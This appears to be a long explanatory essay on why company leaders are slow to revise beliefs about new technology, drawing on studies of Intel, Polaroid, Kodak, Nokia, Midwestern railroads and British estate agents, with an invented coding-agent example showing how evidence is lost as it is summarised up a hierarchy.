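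Suppose that any wafer costs $1,000 to make, and that a wafer of microprocessors sells for $3,000 and a wafer of memories for $1,200 (these figures are invented). The planner gives the next free wafer to microprocessors because it earns a margin of $2,000 instead of $200. One Japanese competitor told its sales force to quote 10% below Intel, and to go another 10% lower if Intel requoted. If Intel matches two such cuts, its memory wafer sells for $972 and loses money. The planner then has even less reason to make memories, and he can see this without any opinion about what sort of company Intel is.

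By the time Grove and his colleagues decided to leave the memory business, only one of Intel's eight chip factories was making memory chips. According to Burgelman, memory's share of research spending stayed high even as its share of factory capacity fell.

Grove says the planners worked in an objective world of numbers while beliefs from earlier successes held the executives back. But the rule also came from a belief. According to Burgelman, Intel adopted it because its people thought a company at the leading edge should earn high margins. That belief was part of the same proud self-image that kept the executives committed to memory chips, though it happened to produce a rule that shifted the factories to other products.

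In mid-1985, after almost a year of argument, Grove asked Intel's chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said at once that the new boss would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves.

Moore answered without hesitation, so he had presumably worked out the answer before. For him at least, the last part of the delay looks more like action lag than interpretation lag. Grove also wonders whether it was an accident that he spent so much time writing a management book as trouble approached, which sounds as if he was avoiding a conclusion rather than failing to reach it.

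Profits from other products sustained what Tedlow (2005), in *The education of Andy Grove*, calls the delusion that memories had a future. Grove says Intel's leaders persevered because they could afford to. Then Intel's profit fell from $198 million in 1984 to less than $2 million in 1985. Their problem was different from the feedback loop of the executive who never tries out the coding agent, because they saw the memory losses every quarter, but for years the losses didn't force a decision.

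### Framing contests

Moore and Grove agreed that Intel should leave the memory business, but the exit took until mid-1986. Grove describes two beliefs that Intel's managers held as firmly as religious dogmas. The first was that memories were the company's "technology drivers", because engineers worked out each new manufacturing process on memory chips, which were easier to test, before using it for other products. The second was that salesmen needed a full range of products, or customers would go elsewhere.

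The managers could have checked the second belief by asking customers. When Intel told them it was leaving the memory business, most had already found other suppliers, and some remarked that it had taken Intel a long time. The memory developers in Oregon, whom Grove had expected to resist, had also known it was coming.

For *Framing Contests* (2008), Sarah Kaplan spent months observing a communications technology firm as its market collapsed in the early 2000s. People there seldom settled disagreements about what was happening by looking at the facts together, because they disagreed about which facts mattered. They competed to get their own frame accepted by building up their credibility, undermining other people's, and recasting proposals to appeal to colleagues with different concerns. They tended to put decisions off unless one frame came to dominate.

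Kaplan argues that frames and power affect each other. A manager with authority can impose a frame, but in uncertain times a person with a persuasive frame can also gain authority. Grove had plenty of authority and still struggled to impose his frame. He once asked a wavering senior manager to write down Intel's position on memory chips, hoping to hold him to it, but the attempt failed. The head of the memory business couldn't accept leaving that business, even after months of discussion, and moved to another job. His successor promised to do no research on new products, then persuaded Grove to let him finish the projects already under way, for chips that both men knew Intel would never sell.

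At Polaroid the dispute ended quickly because the people who held the old assumptions were in charge. Intel's middle managers never had to win an argument, because the allocation rule let them act on what they saw. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, adds that Intel's exit was easier because microprocessors were already profitable and growing. Polaroid's digital group had no profitable, growing business to offer its managers.

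### Kodak saw it coming

Kodak is the usual example of a company blind to digital photography. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) tested that story in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*. They interviewed 27 people involved in Kodak's digital efforts, from project managers to a chief executive, who had worked there for an average of 24 years. They checked these memories against annual reports from 1958 to 2006, company speeches, technical reports and financial filings, and traced 24 major decisions between 1972 and 2007.

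Kodak forecasts from as early as 1978 anticipated that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. The timing proved accurate, as sales of digital cameras caught up with sales of film cameras in 2002.

The company also acted on it. From the early 1980s it spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. In 1986 it built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels, and in 1991 it introduced a digital camera for professionals. It set up separate digital units, ran an incubator for employees' start-ups and hired two chief executives from technology companies. In 2004 and 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company, but it struggled to make money on them and went bankrupt in 2012.

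Vinokurova and Kapoor found only limited evidence of inertia at Kodak, and the closest match was in photocopiers. Kodak launched an excellent copier in 1976 but never built the national sales and service force needed to challenge Xerox, partly because it was used to selling products to dealers, while copier companies rented out machines and charged by the copy. Vinokurova and Kapoor see little connection between that hesitation and Kodak's bankruptcy 36 years later, which they attribute to three other causes.

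The first is high aspirations. Until the late 1990s, Kodak's leaders compared each digital project's earnings with film's, and almost nothing earns as much as film did.

Uncertainty also made the evidence about digital photography hard to interpret. In 1981 Sony showed a prototype electronic camera that recorded about 280,000 pixels, while a frame of ordinary film held the equivalent of 18 to 20 million. Sony first expected to charge about $660, but the camera cost $4,000 when it went on sale in America in 1987. Most film cameras then in use had cost under $50. Consumers also needed batteries that lasted, computers that could handle the files and printers that could print them, and nobody knew when all of these would arrive. George Fisher, who became Kodak's chief executive in 1993, expected the change too soon. "We thought that digital would come fast," he said, but Kodak lost $440 million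 on digital in 1997, the year he had expected it to break even.

The third is an "illusion of resilience", in which the old technology thrives for years because something is delaying the new one. Film continued to grow and earn high profits through the 1990s. Film should have sold well in 1990 whether or not digital photography was going to take over in the 2000s. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and by Bayes' rule a good year for film was almost no evidence either way. But Kodak could see film's profits alongside digital's losses, and it must have been hard to keep accepting the losses.

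The published version, Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, likewise stresses high expectations in an uncertain environment.

Gavetti instead groups Kodak with Polaroid as a case of cognitive inertia. He accepts that in most such cases the company saw the shift coming, but argues that it then invested half-heartedly because the necessary changes conflicted with its leaders' core beliefs. So the 1978 forecasts don't refute him. The size of Kodak's effort is better evidence against him, particularly the dozens of digital products it brought to market. Research spending alone wouldn't set Kodak apart, since Polaroid also spent heavily on research and then held back the camera.

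Some of Vinokurova and Kapoor's evidence is weaker than the rest. Former Kodak managers have an obvious interest in remembering themselves as far-sighted, although the documents support their account on the main points. Vinokurova and Kapoor also treat the frequent rewriting of Kodak's official description of its business as a sign that the company wasn't attached to a fixed identity. But the rewriting began in 1994, and the description had hardly changed in the previous 22 years, when Kodak was supposedly searching widely.

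"High aspirations" differ from an outdated frame because facts about cameras can correct only the frame, although the two can look alike, since Polaroid's managers also compared digital with film. If a manager believes that nobody can make money on cameras, a profitable camera company is evidence that he is wrong. But no fact about cameras will persuade a manager who already accepts that they earn a little and thinks Kodak shouldn't settle for that. Kodak seems to have had more of the second problem, though the two are easily confused when managers discuss budgets.

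| | Polaroid | Intel | Kodak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people inside knew | They could build a consumer digital camera by 1993 | Japanese memory chips were better and cheaper by the early 1980s | Digital would probably replace film in the 2000s |
| How leaders judged it | Profit comes from film | Intel is a memory company | A new business should earn what film earns |
| Who saw it differently | The digital imaging group | Customers, planners and some engineers | No group with an agreed alternative |
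| What happened | Camera launched in 1996, bankruptcy in 2001 | Exit decided in 1985 and completed in 1986 | Decades of digital investment, bankruptcy in 2012 |

Intel, the company that survived, is the clearest case of interpretation lag by the four questions set out earlier. Its leaders had the evidence, people around them read it better, and an earlier exit would have saved money. Polaroid meets the first two criteria, but it is doubtful whether its managers' reading was unreasonable or whether a better one would have rescued the company. Kodak's leaders mostly read the evidence correctly. Unlike at Nokia, the delay at these three companies did not depend mainly on staff hiding bad news from their superiors.

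### The explanation from incentives

Economists have a simpler account, in which leaders understand the new technology but would lose money by adopting it. Kenneth Arrow made the basic argument in 1962. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from film and could earn $40 million a year from digital cameras. A newcomer to the camera business would gain $40 million. If the film company's own cameras replaced film, it would give up $100 million to get $40 million.

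That assumes film would have survived if the company had stayed out. Let p be the probability that rivals will kill film anyway. Staying out is then worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, and entering is worth 40, so the company should enter if p is above 60%. An executive who puts p at 30% will stay out and one who puts it at 90% will enter, even if both own the same shares and earn the same bonus. Their incentives affect the decision only through a belief about the technology, which can be out of date.

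The calculation is too simple for Kodak's case, because digital cameras lost money for years while film stayed profitable. Even a company certain that film would die in 2005 could have had good reason in 1990 to wait before moving to digital.

People at Kodak were open about the conflict. C. E. K. Mees, the founding director of its research laboratories, recognised the threat to film without any interpretation lag. In the 1950s he said that he found the company's work on photocopying interesting but hated to see it, because it would only make it easier for others to displace film eventually.

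*Inertia and Incentives*, a 2005 paper by Kaplan and Henderson, argues that explanations based on beliefs and on incentives are hard to separate inside a company. Economists can explain why managers do what they are paid to do, but not why a company keeps paying them for the wrong things after the market has changed. Kaplan and Henderson suggest that a pay scheme reflects beliefs about what leads to success. Leaders who believe film margins matter reward managers for them, and the rewards strengthen the managers' own belief in their importance. Because beliefs and rewards develop together, a new chief executive who changes only one may find that the other undoes the change.

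A disagreement between departments is weak evidence of an outdated frame, because each side may believe what suits it. That happened at Polaroid, where the digital group believed in digital cameras, which its members' careers depended on, and senior managers believed in film, which paid for everything. The opinions of people with no stake are more useful. Grove drew this lesson from customers who thought Intel had been slow, remarking that those without an emotional stake can see sooner what needs doing.

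### Hindsight and the missing companies

Nearly everyone who reads about Kodak knows how the story ends. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of how likely it was. In one experiment, participants read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some weren't told how it ended, and each of the others was told that one of four outcomes had occurred. Fischhoff then asked them how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Participants who hadn't been told an ending put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half.

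Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. Fischhoff found that being told the outcome changed which facts in an account of events people considered important, and that they were largely unaware of this influence.

People now single out Kodak's decision not to sell the first portable digital camera, which its engineer Steve Sasson built in 1975. Managers objected that the camera was expensive, its pictures were coarse and customers wouldn't want to look at photographs on a television. Those objections were reasonable in 1975, and the camera was one of many directions the company could have taken. In 1972 Kodak had bought a maker of magnetic recording heads because television studios were moving from film to tape. It was also working on copiers, and in 1988 it paid $5.1 billion for a drug company. Someone choosing among options like these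 in 1980 would have had no obvious reason to pick Sasson's camera.

People also simplify stories of failure as they retell them. Raffaelli and colleagues contrast Netflix with the video rental chain Blockbuster. In their account, Blockbuster's leaders rejected a partnership with Netflix in 2000 because it didn't fit a business built on shops. But Raffaelli and colleagues also quote a former Blockbuster chief executive who regretted that the company had later abandoned its online strategy, so its leaders had at some point seen enough evidence to start one.

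Case studies have a second problem, which careful reading of any one company can't fix. People write about companies that failed spectacularly, or nearly did. Suppose 100 companies face a new technology, 60 of them cling to the old frame, and 30% fail whether they cling to it or not. Of the 30 that fail, 18 clung to the old frame. A researcher who studies only the failures finds that most of them clung to it and has a convincing explanation for why they failed. The researcher would have to study the 70 survivors too to discover that 42 of them, also 60%, had done the same.

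Fujifilm, Kodak's smaller rival, survived. It spent about the same share of its sales on research as Kodak. It also moved into pharmaceuticals because a film maker knows a lot about chemistry, which is much the same reasoning that had led Kodak to buy a drug company. Kodak's purchase, however, became part of the story of a company that had lost its way. Hewlett-Packard also survived, even though it shared the belief that ruined Polaroid, that a company should sell hardware cheaply and make its profit on expensive supplies. Hewlett-Packard made its profit on printer ink, and Kodak's attempt to undercut that profit after 2005 ended in bankruptcy.

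Intel's reputation also depends on how things turned out. The 386, the microprocessor on which it staked its future, was a huge success. If it had failed, the exit from memory chips might now be remembered as a panic by executives who gave up the business they had created. Intel's reputation also depends on which years are considered. The Innovation Show describes how the company's success in microprocessors later narrowed its attention in turn, which Burgelman calls co-evolutionary lock-in.

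A few years after Intel left the memory business, Grove came close to making the opposite mistake. Engineers across the industry admired a new, more elegant processor design called RISC, and Grove wavered between it and the older design that Intel's business depended on. Intel put a RISC chip on the cover of its annual report. Two of his executives, Craig Kinnie and Dennis Carter, told him bluntly that he would be throwing away one of the most profitable franchises in business, and he gave in. "We almost wrecked the company," he told Tedlow. Kinnie and Carter were defending the established product against an exciting new technology, as Polaroid's senior managers had done, and Grove remained grateful to them.

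## What happens to evidence on its way up the hierarchy

The executive and the engineer in the invented company got the same table on the same day. In a large organisation, several people would probably have summarised the results before the executive saw them. If she then disagreed with the engineer, she might have an outdated mental model, or she might have correctly read a summary that left out what mattered.

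### From a test result to a board slide

Suppose the engineer reads the records of 100 half-day jobs that the coding agent attempted and finds that it completed 31. In 45 of the 69 failures, it wrote working code but couldn't save it because it didn't have permission to change the files. He could fix that in an afternoon, and the agent might then complete as many as 76 of the jobs. The result reaches the board three documents later.

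| Document | What it contains | What its reader can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's records | 100 attempts, 31 successes, the reason for each failure | |
| Team summary | Success on half-day jobs up from 2% to 31%, some failures fixable | That "some" means 45, and that the fix takes an afternoon |
| Management report | Average success up from 44% to 69% | Which jobs improved |
| Board slide | AI coding tools: good progress, human review still needed | How much progress, and who decided that review is needed |

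The management report averages the results for the three job lengths in the original table. Every document is accurate, and nobody has hidden anything. But managers could have put the same words on a slide about an agent that had improved only on 15-minute jobs. If they would have used those words either way, the slide's likelihood ratio for improvement on half-day jobs is 1, so a director who reads it and doesn't change her mind about those jobs has no interpretation lag.

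James March and Herbert Simon's 1958 book *Organizations* uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can't check the conclusion, so she has to decide how far to trust whoever sent it. She also can't see the sender's doubts. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, some experts leave these out on purpose because they feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would suggest more precision than they have. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is.

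Large companies need summaries because no board member could read 3,000 records from 30 teams that each ran 100 trials. Whoever writes a summary uses a mental model to choose what to keep. A team leader who still thinks of the agent as a tool for small jobs will put the 97% success rate on 15-minute jobs first and the half-day result in an appendix. His interpretation lag then causes information lag for everyone above him, so an observer who looks only at the boardroom will blame the wrong people.

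Some evidence may be lost before anyone consciously chooses what to leave out. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an experiment in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age, which they expected to use in a speech contest. Some thought the contest's sponsor favoured the change, and others thought it was opposed. A week later, they remembered the points that would please their audience better than those that wouldn't. An engineer preparing for a board meeting could forget unwelcome results in the same way, though a technical result may be easier to remember than a debating point.

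### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Summaries can lose good news as easily as bad, as in the table. But people also hold back bad news in particular. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, a name Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined in 1970 from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to remove the obvious reasons for keeping quiet, such as the recipient's past behaviour, a working relationship with the recipient, or any reward or punishment the messenger might expect.

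Even strangers can be reluctant to pass on bad news. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people returned more of the cards with good news for the addressee than cards with bad news, except in Madrid.

Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017), Dibble asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their average reluctance to tell was 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Reluctance was the same whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email, and was mainly associated with a fear of upsetting the friend. But in *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends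 and Strangers* (2013), 330 women in pairs actually gave each other the news, and the results better fitted the explanation that messengers were protecting their own image.

Employees may withhold bad news because the recipient has a temper or decides who gets promoted. Rosen and Tesser removed these reasons from their experiment. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several earlier studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting upwards. They seemed to do this most when they wanted promotion and didn't trust their supervisor, though the evidence is inconsistent.

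Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees who were studying part time for business degrees. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. The fears they mentioned most often were being labelled, for example as a "troublemaker" (30%), and damaging relationships they relied on (27.5%). A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared losing a job or a promotion. The 34 out of 40 is less striking than it looks, because participants had volunteered for a study about speaking up and a single occasion was enough to count.

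They most often avoided discussing the poor performance of a colleague or boss, and next most often problems with how the organisation worked. Neither is a technical finding, but an engineer who reports that a project is a year late is usually also reporting that somebody managed it badly.

Mild reluctance to pass on bad news adds up in a tall hierarchy. If bad news must go through three people to reach the top, and each passes it on 80% of the time, about half of it arrives (0.8³ = 51%).

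### Organisational silence

Organisational silence is the widespread withholding of bad news or doubts from superiors. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken set out a theory of it in 2000, blaming managers more than timid staff. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version, they argue that managers fear negative feedback and find it less believable and more threatening when it comes from below. Many managers also hold unstated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that those at the top know best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers therefore make decisions among themselves, seldom ask for opinions and treat objections as resistance to change.

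Employees may conclude together, on thin evidence, that speaking up is dangerous. If someone criticises a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events and spread the story. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet about a problem, 26 believed that co-workers knew about it and were also uncomfortable raising it.

Morrison and Milliken warn that top managers may take silence for agreement. Suppose a leader knows that three projects in ten get into serious trouble, and she has heard nothing bad about a particular project. If warnings from a troubled project reach her half the time, the silence should lower her estimate of trouble from 30% to 18%. If a warning has to go through three people in turn, and each passes it on only half the time, one warning in eight reaches her, and the silence should lower her estimate only to 27%. A leader who assumes that her staff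 would always tell her will lower it to zero, because she has the wrong model of her own organisation, even though she may understand the technology well.

Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be worse in organisations with many levels of management or a top team that has been together for a long time. They also expect a wider gap between top managers and staff in firms that hire their leaders from outside, yet they recommend bringing in new top managers as one way to end an established silence. These are hypotheses, and they said at the time that there had been little systematic research.

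### Nokia, 2005–2010

Nokia's share of the world smartphone market fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and its share rose from 3% to 16% over the same period. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) investigated why Nokia, with so much money and so many engineers, failed to produce a phone to match the iPhone. Between November 2012 and February 2014 they conducted 76 interviews, averaging 80 minutes, with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They asked people at different levels separately about the same events, and compared the answers with press coverage and with internal documents that some interviewees supplied.

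Nokia's top managers had a good idea of the iPhone's specifications about a year before its launch, and the chief executive told his subordinates to do something about Nokia's lack of touch screens. The top managers were afraid of Apple and Google, and also of investors, who might punish them for one bad quarter.

Nokia's main difficulty was Symbian, its smartphone operating system. Top managers knew it was inferior to Apple's, but its planned replacement, MeeGo, was years away, and they feared that admitting the problem would ruin sales and morale. In 2007 the chief executive said publicly that nothing he had seen from Apple required Nokia to change its thinking. Internally, top managers demanded touch-screen phones quickly without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers who questioned the direction were told that their job was to carry it out.

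The middle managers mostly feared people inside Nokia. Many had seen or heard about the rages of the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, and one executive pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. During reorganisations people had to reapply for their jobs, and Finland had few comparable employers. The managers also feared their colleagues. A manager who said a deadline was impossible could lose resources to someone who promised to meet it, and one senior software manager recalled that his responsibilities were cut in this way.

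So they promised what their bosses wanted. Some hid poor usability test results or built demonstrations to fake progress. One software unit expected to be late but said nothing, because it thought another unit would have to admit a delay first. A middle manager said top management "was directly lied to" and recalled a supervisor telling him to move the points on a chart before it went to senior executives.

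Nokia's top managers admitted that none of them had real software expertise, so they couldn't judge a prototype themselves. One recalled that phones came out a year or two late, but that people always said they were a month or two from completion. These estimates affected what the company tried to fix. An improvement that takes six months will delay a phone by four months if launch is two months away, but it might not delay the phone at all if launch is really 18 months away. Nokia's leaders kept putting off such improvements.

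Meanwhile Nokia was running 40 to 50 product programmes a year, and its product units kept asking for their own changes to Symbian. Its first touch-screen phone sold well in 2008 but was about a year and a half late. The N97, launched in 2009 to displace the iPhone, worked so badly that it shocked a top manager. Nokia replaced its chief executive in September 2010 and allied with Microsoft for its phone software in February 2011. Microsoft bought the phone business in 2013.

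On the four questions for any case, Nokia's leaders had the evidence about their rivals but lacked much of the evidence about their own software. That gap was mostly information lag, which they had helped to cause by frightening the people who knew. But some warnings did reach the leaders, who seem to have misread them or refused to read them. A senior MeeGo manager remembered telling them about a delay of at least six months and being told that the team would have to run faster. One top manager said they had believed the promises partly because the alternative, becoming a mere hardware maker, was horrible.

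Vuori and Huy argue that cognitive inertia can't adequately explain Nokia's failure, because its top managers recognised the threat early. But their interviews suggest that managers lower down had an outdated frame. Several middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster radio standard of the time. They were judging phones by their radio technology just as software was becoming the main difference between them. They also compared Nokia's planned phones with those its competitors already sold. This resembles the information filters that Henderson and Clark found among makers of chip equipment, and the leaders' public reassurances can only have reinforced it.

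### How much Nokia's case can show

Vuori and Huy's interviews began about two years after Nokia replaced its chief executive, when everyone knew the outcome. A middle manager may prefer to remember a frightening boss rather than his own poor software, and a top manager may prefer to remember dishonest subordinates. Interviewees also recalled different dates. One remembered learning about the iPhone a year before its launch, and another remembered hearing about it in autumn 2005, more than a year and a half before.

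However, both groups admitted things that made them look bad, and some of the evidence is from the time. A former employee wrote about Nokia's "atmosphere of fear" in 2008, and two others had made personal notes between 2005 and 2007 about fear among colleagues. Vuori and Huy showed their account to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 Nokia managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied in writing, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. We can't count the other 294 as agreeing, for the reason Morrison and Milliken give.

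Vuori and Huy also studied only one company, Nokia, which they chose because it was an extreme case, and they don't claim that fear alone caused its decline. Steve Jobs frightened Apple's managers too. Vuori and Huy suggest that his technical knowledge made him harder to mislead, but they based this comparison on published accounts rather than interviews at Apple.

In *Who Killed Nokia?*, their own summary for INSEAD Knowledge, Huy and Vuori reject the usual explanations that Nokia had inferior technology, was complacent or didn't see the iPhone coming. Anonymous readers, many of whom said they had worked at Nokia, replied with other explanations. Several blamed Stephen Elop, the chief executive who chose Microsoft. His decision may explain what happened afterwards, but he arrived too late to be responsible for the N97 or most of the fall in market share. Others blamed a distracting move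 into services such as music and maps, or a production system that required Nokia to forecast the market 18 months ahead. Some recognised the fearful culture, while others remembered respectful debate.

One commenter blamed the bonuses paid for reaching project milestones, saying these gave staff a reason to distort the figures. Nobody can verify the comment, but it is a serious alternative to fear as an explanation, since people protecting a bonus would send up the same optimistic reports as people afraid of being shouted at. Vuori and Huy asked some middle managers directly whether they had been calculating their own interests. The managers said they had acted out of fear, though people may not be the best judges of their own motives.

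Nokia might have lost even with honest reports. Apple had spent years developing its computer software before adapting it for a phone. Better information would probably have helped most by persuading Nokia to give up its own operating system sooner. Samsung adopted Google's Android and later prospered, but in 2010 it still had only 8% of the smartphone market.

### What staff and leaders can each see

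According to one Nokia manager, anyone with enough technical knowledge could try a prototype and see how much work was left. Trying it teaches them things that no summary contains, because the writer of a summary answers only the questions they thought of. When the coding agent fails, the engineer can change the task slightly and run it again, or look at where it went wrong. The executive, who has only the 31% figure, would need to know what to ask and then wait for an answer.

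Using the agent herself would help, but a few attempts won't tell her how often it succeeds. On the engineer's figures, it has a one in three chance of failing all of the first three half-day jobs she gives it, and she might then trust her own experience over 100 careful trials. She would learn more from examining how it failed than from counting the failures. She should also pick the jobs herself rather than rely on demonstrations, which Nokia's executives saw too.

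Staff can also be misled by their own experience. Nokia's top managers met network operators and saw what rivals were building. Middle managers had little contact with customers, and their superiors discouraged them from looking outside the company. A middle manager who thought the iPhone was a bad phone needed to hear what the top managers knew. In the invented company, the engineer knows his own team's trials in detail, but the executive may have results from 30 teams. If the agent did well only in his team's trials, she has good reason to ask whether their tasks were unusually easy.

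## Studies of how late firms change their beliefs

Vuori and Huy interviewed Nokia's managers years after the events, and much of what we know about Intel comes from Grove's memoir. To measure how late a belief changes, researchers need yearly records of what managers said at the time, preferably from several firms. A few have found such records in letters to shareholders and repeated surveys.

### How a letter to shareholders becomes data

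*Cognitive Change, Strategic Action, and Organizational Renewal* (Barr, Stimpert and Huff, 1992) used 50 annual letters in which leaders of public companies explained their results to shareholders. It turned the letters into cause maps, which are diagrams of what the writers claim causes what.

In one passage, managers explained that freak weather had delayed the opening of shipping on the Great Lakes, which had held back the season's iron ore traffic. The coder records the weather, the late opening and the ore traffic as separate concepts. She draws an arrow with a plus sign from the weather to the late opening, because the weather increased the delay, and one with a minus sign from the late opening to the ore traffic, because the delay reduced it. She also merges phrases that mean the same thing. The coding rules, adapted from a scheme by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, allow nine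 kinds of relationship, including "does not matter for" and "is an example of".

Comparing the maps for different years shows when the explanation changed. Barr and colleagues gave more weight to concepts that stayed and gained connections, and to arrows that changed sign. They ignored traffic from the Korean War, which appeared in one company's 1950 map and then vanished. The same company's early maps showed higher freight rates improving its results, but by 1958 its managers were arguing that rates had to fall.

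Two coders agreed on about 93% of their codes, which suggests that they understood the letters in the same way, but not that the managers believed what they had signed. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that public relations staff may have written parts of the letters, and that companies almost certainly leave out anything unflattering about their top managers. But they add that executives said in informal conversation that they were closely involved in these letters, particularly in bad years.

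They also accept that a letter may appear well after its writers changed their minds, but consider exact timing less important over 25 years. Timing matters more when measuring a lag. If the earlier company's letters run one year behind its managers' thinking and the later company's run three years behind, an eight-year gap between the letters means the managers changed their minds six years apart.

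Interviews avoid some of these problems. *Comparative Cause Mapping of Organizational Cognitions* describes how to build maps from interviews with managers, translating each person's wording into standard terms so that the maps can be compared. An interviewer can also ask what a manager meant. But an interview now about what a railroad chairman believed in 1951 would have to rely on his memory.

### Two railroads

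The 50 letters came from two railroads in the American Midwest, the Chicago and North Western and the Rock Island, and covered 1949 to 1973. The companies were similar in size, territory and freight. In that time, railroads' share of traffic among the major forms of transport fell from 58% to 38%, while trucks gained. The Rock Island went bankrupt in the mid-1970s, but the North Western was still in business when Barr and colleagues published their study.

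At first, the two companies explained their troubles in much the same way. In 1951, weather, government and the economy made up 60% of the concepts in the Rock Island's map and 50% of those in the North Western's. In 1956 the North Western's map changed, and about seven in ten of its concepts now concerned productivity, management and the company's own costs. The Rock Island's map didn't change in a similar way until 1964.

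The failing company, the Rock Island, noticed the new competition earlier than Barr and colleagues had expected. Its 1950 letter already contained eight concepts about competition from trucks, airlines, barges and pipelines, but its managers attributed seven of the eight to unfair government regulation. A few years later they described the loss of traffic as a temporary adjustment, and from 1957 to 1961 competition disappeared from the map. On this evidence the company had almost no information lag and about 14 years of interpretation lag.

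Both companies acted when their maps changed. The North Western planned to cut costs, raise productivity and improve its track maintenance. The Rock Island, which had put off maintenance for years, proposed to merge with the Union Pacific, a stronger railroad. The Rock Island's later letters were largely about waiting for the government to approve the merger.

The obvious conclusion is that the North Western's managers were better at learning, but the companies' accounts suggest another explanation.

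| Operating income as a share of revenue | 1949 | 1953 | 1956 | 1960 | 1964 | 1968 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Western | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Rock Island | 16.0% | 19.3% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | −3.0% | −5.5% |

The North Western was already poor when the study began, while the Rock Island was doing well. If we count from when operating income first fell below 5% of revenue, the Rock Island took four years to change its explanation, and the North Western took at least seven. With a threshold of 10%, the Rock Island took seven years, and the North Western again took at least seven. The Rock Island's managers were therefore no slower to change their explanation once the trouble reached their own accounts. Two companies can't settle the matter, but Barr and colleagues also found some support for the idea that prosperity delays a change of mind.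 Intel's leaders likewise kept making memory chips while they could afford to.

Each map also changed in the year a new chairman arrived. Ben Heineman, who took over the North Western in 1956, was a corporate lawyer with little railroad experience. Jervis Langdon, who took over the Rock Island in 1964, had been a railroad lawyer for 34 years and had helped plan the merger of another declining railroad with a stronger one. The maps may have changed because the new chairmen already held different beliefs from their predecessors, rather than because anyone changed his mind.

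Barr and colleagues' study suggests that the North Western's managers were revising their beliefs gradually before Heineman arrived. Concepts had been entering and leaving the map of their beliefs for at least six years. By 1954 they were already comparing the company unfavourably with competitors and asking the government to let it drop unprofitable routes. The Rock Island's map shows little sign of such gradual change before 1964, and two other changes of leader there brought no major change of strategy.

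It is also unclear how wrong the Rock Island's old explanation was. Regulators did restrict what railroads could charge and which lines they could close, and the industry's finances improved after Congress removed many of these restrictions in 1980. But the North Western still found costs to cut under the same regulators. A railroad that wanted looser rules also had a reason to blame regulators in public, whatever its managers thought in private. However, the Rock Island's managers attributed good years to outside causes too, such as bumper harvests. People who were only making excuses would probably have taken the credit, which suggests that the managers meant what they wrote.

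### Estate agents in a falling market

Hodgkinson (1997), in *Cognitive Inertia in a Turbulent Market*, surveyed British estate agents about their beliefs as a housing boom turned into a slump. He collected completed questionnaires from 208 people in 58 firms at the start of the recession, and from 114 of them, in 41 firms, 12 to 18 months later.

The fullest account is Hodgkinson's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Cognition in a Mature Industry* (1993). Estate agents rated 20 types of business, such as "my major competitor" and "an estate agent owned by a building society", on 21 characteristics, including market share and standard of service. Hodgkinson used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that places items with similar ratings close together on a chart. The agents' answers fitted a chart with two dimensions, which he called market power and quality.

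The respondents knew the market had fallen. Their average rating of how lively it was dropped from 3.09 to 2.33, by far the largest change in the survey. But their picture of the competition hardly changed. The first chart accounted for 98% of the variation in the second, and the average weight they gave to quality relative to market power went from −0.18 to −0.19. Their reported strategies didn't change noticeably either.

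Dropouts can distort a survey like this, so Hodgkinson compared them with the respondents who stayed. The two groups had started with nearly the same views, except that those who dropped out had been more optimistic about growth.

The 98% is for the group as a whole, and individuals were less consistent. The correlation between a person's weighting in the first survey and in the second was 0.57, so the first answer accounts for only about a third of the variation in the second. Some of the rest must be noise, but some agents may really have changed their minds in opposite directions, so that their changes cancelled out in the average.

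The questionnaire might also have missed new ideas. It asked about the same 20 types of business and the same 21 qualities both times, so an agent who had come to see competition in other terms had no way to report it.

Hodgkinson takes the results as support for cognitive inertia and argues that the agents were stuck with strategies that no longer suited the market. But a slump in house sales doesn't obviously change what distinguishes one estate agent from another. If big chains still had the power and some small firms still gave better service, the agents' old view of their competitors was still accurate. Since hardly any firms changed their view, he couldn't check whether those that did fared better.

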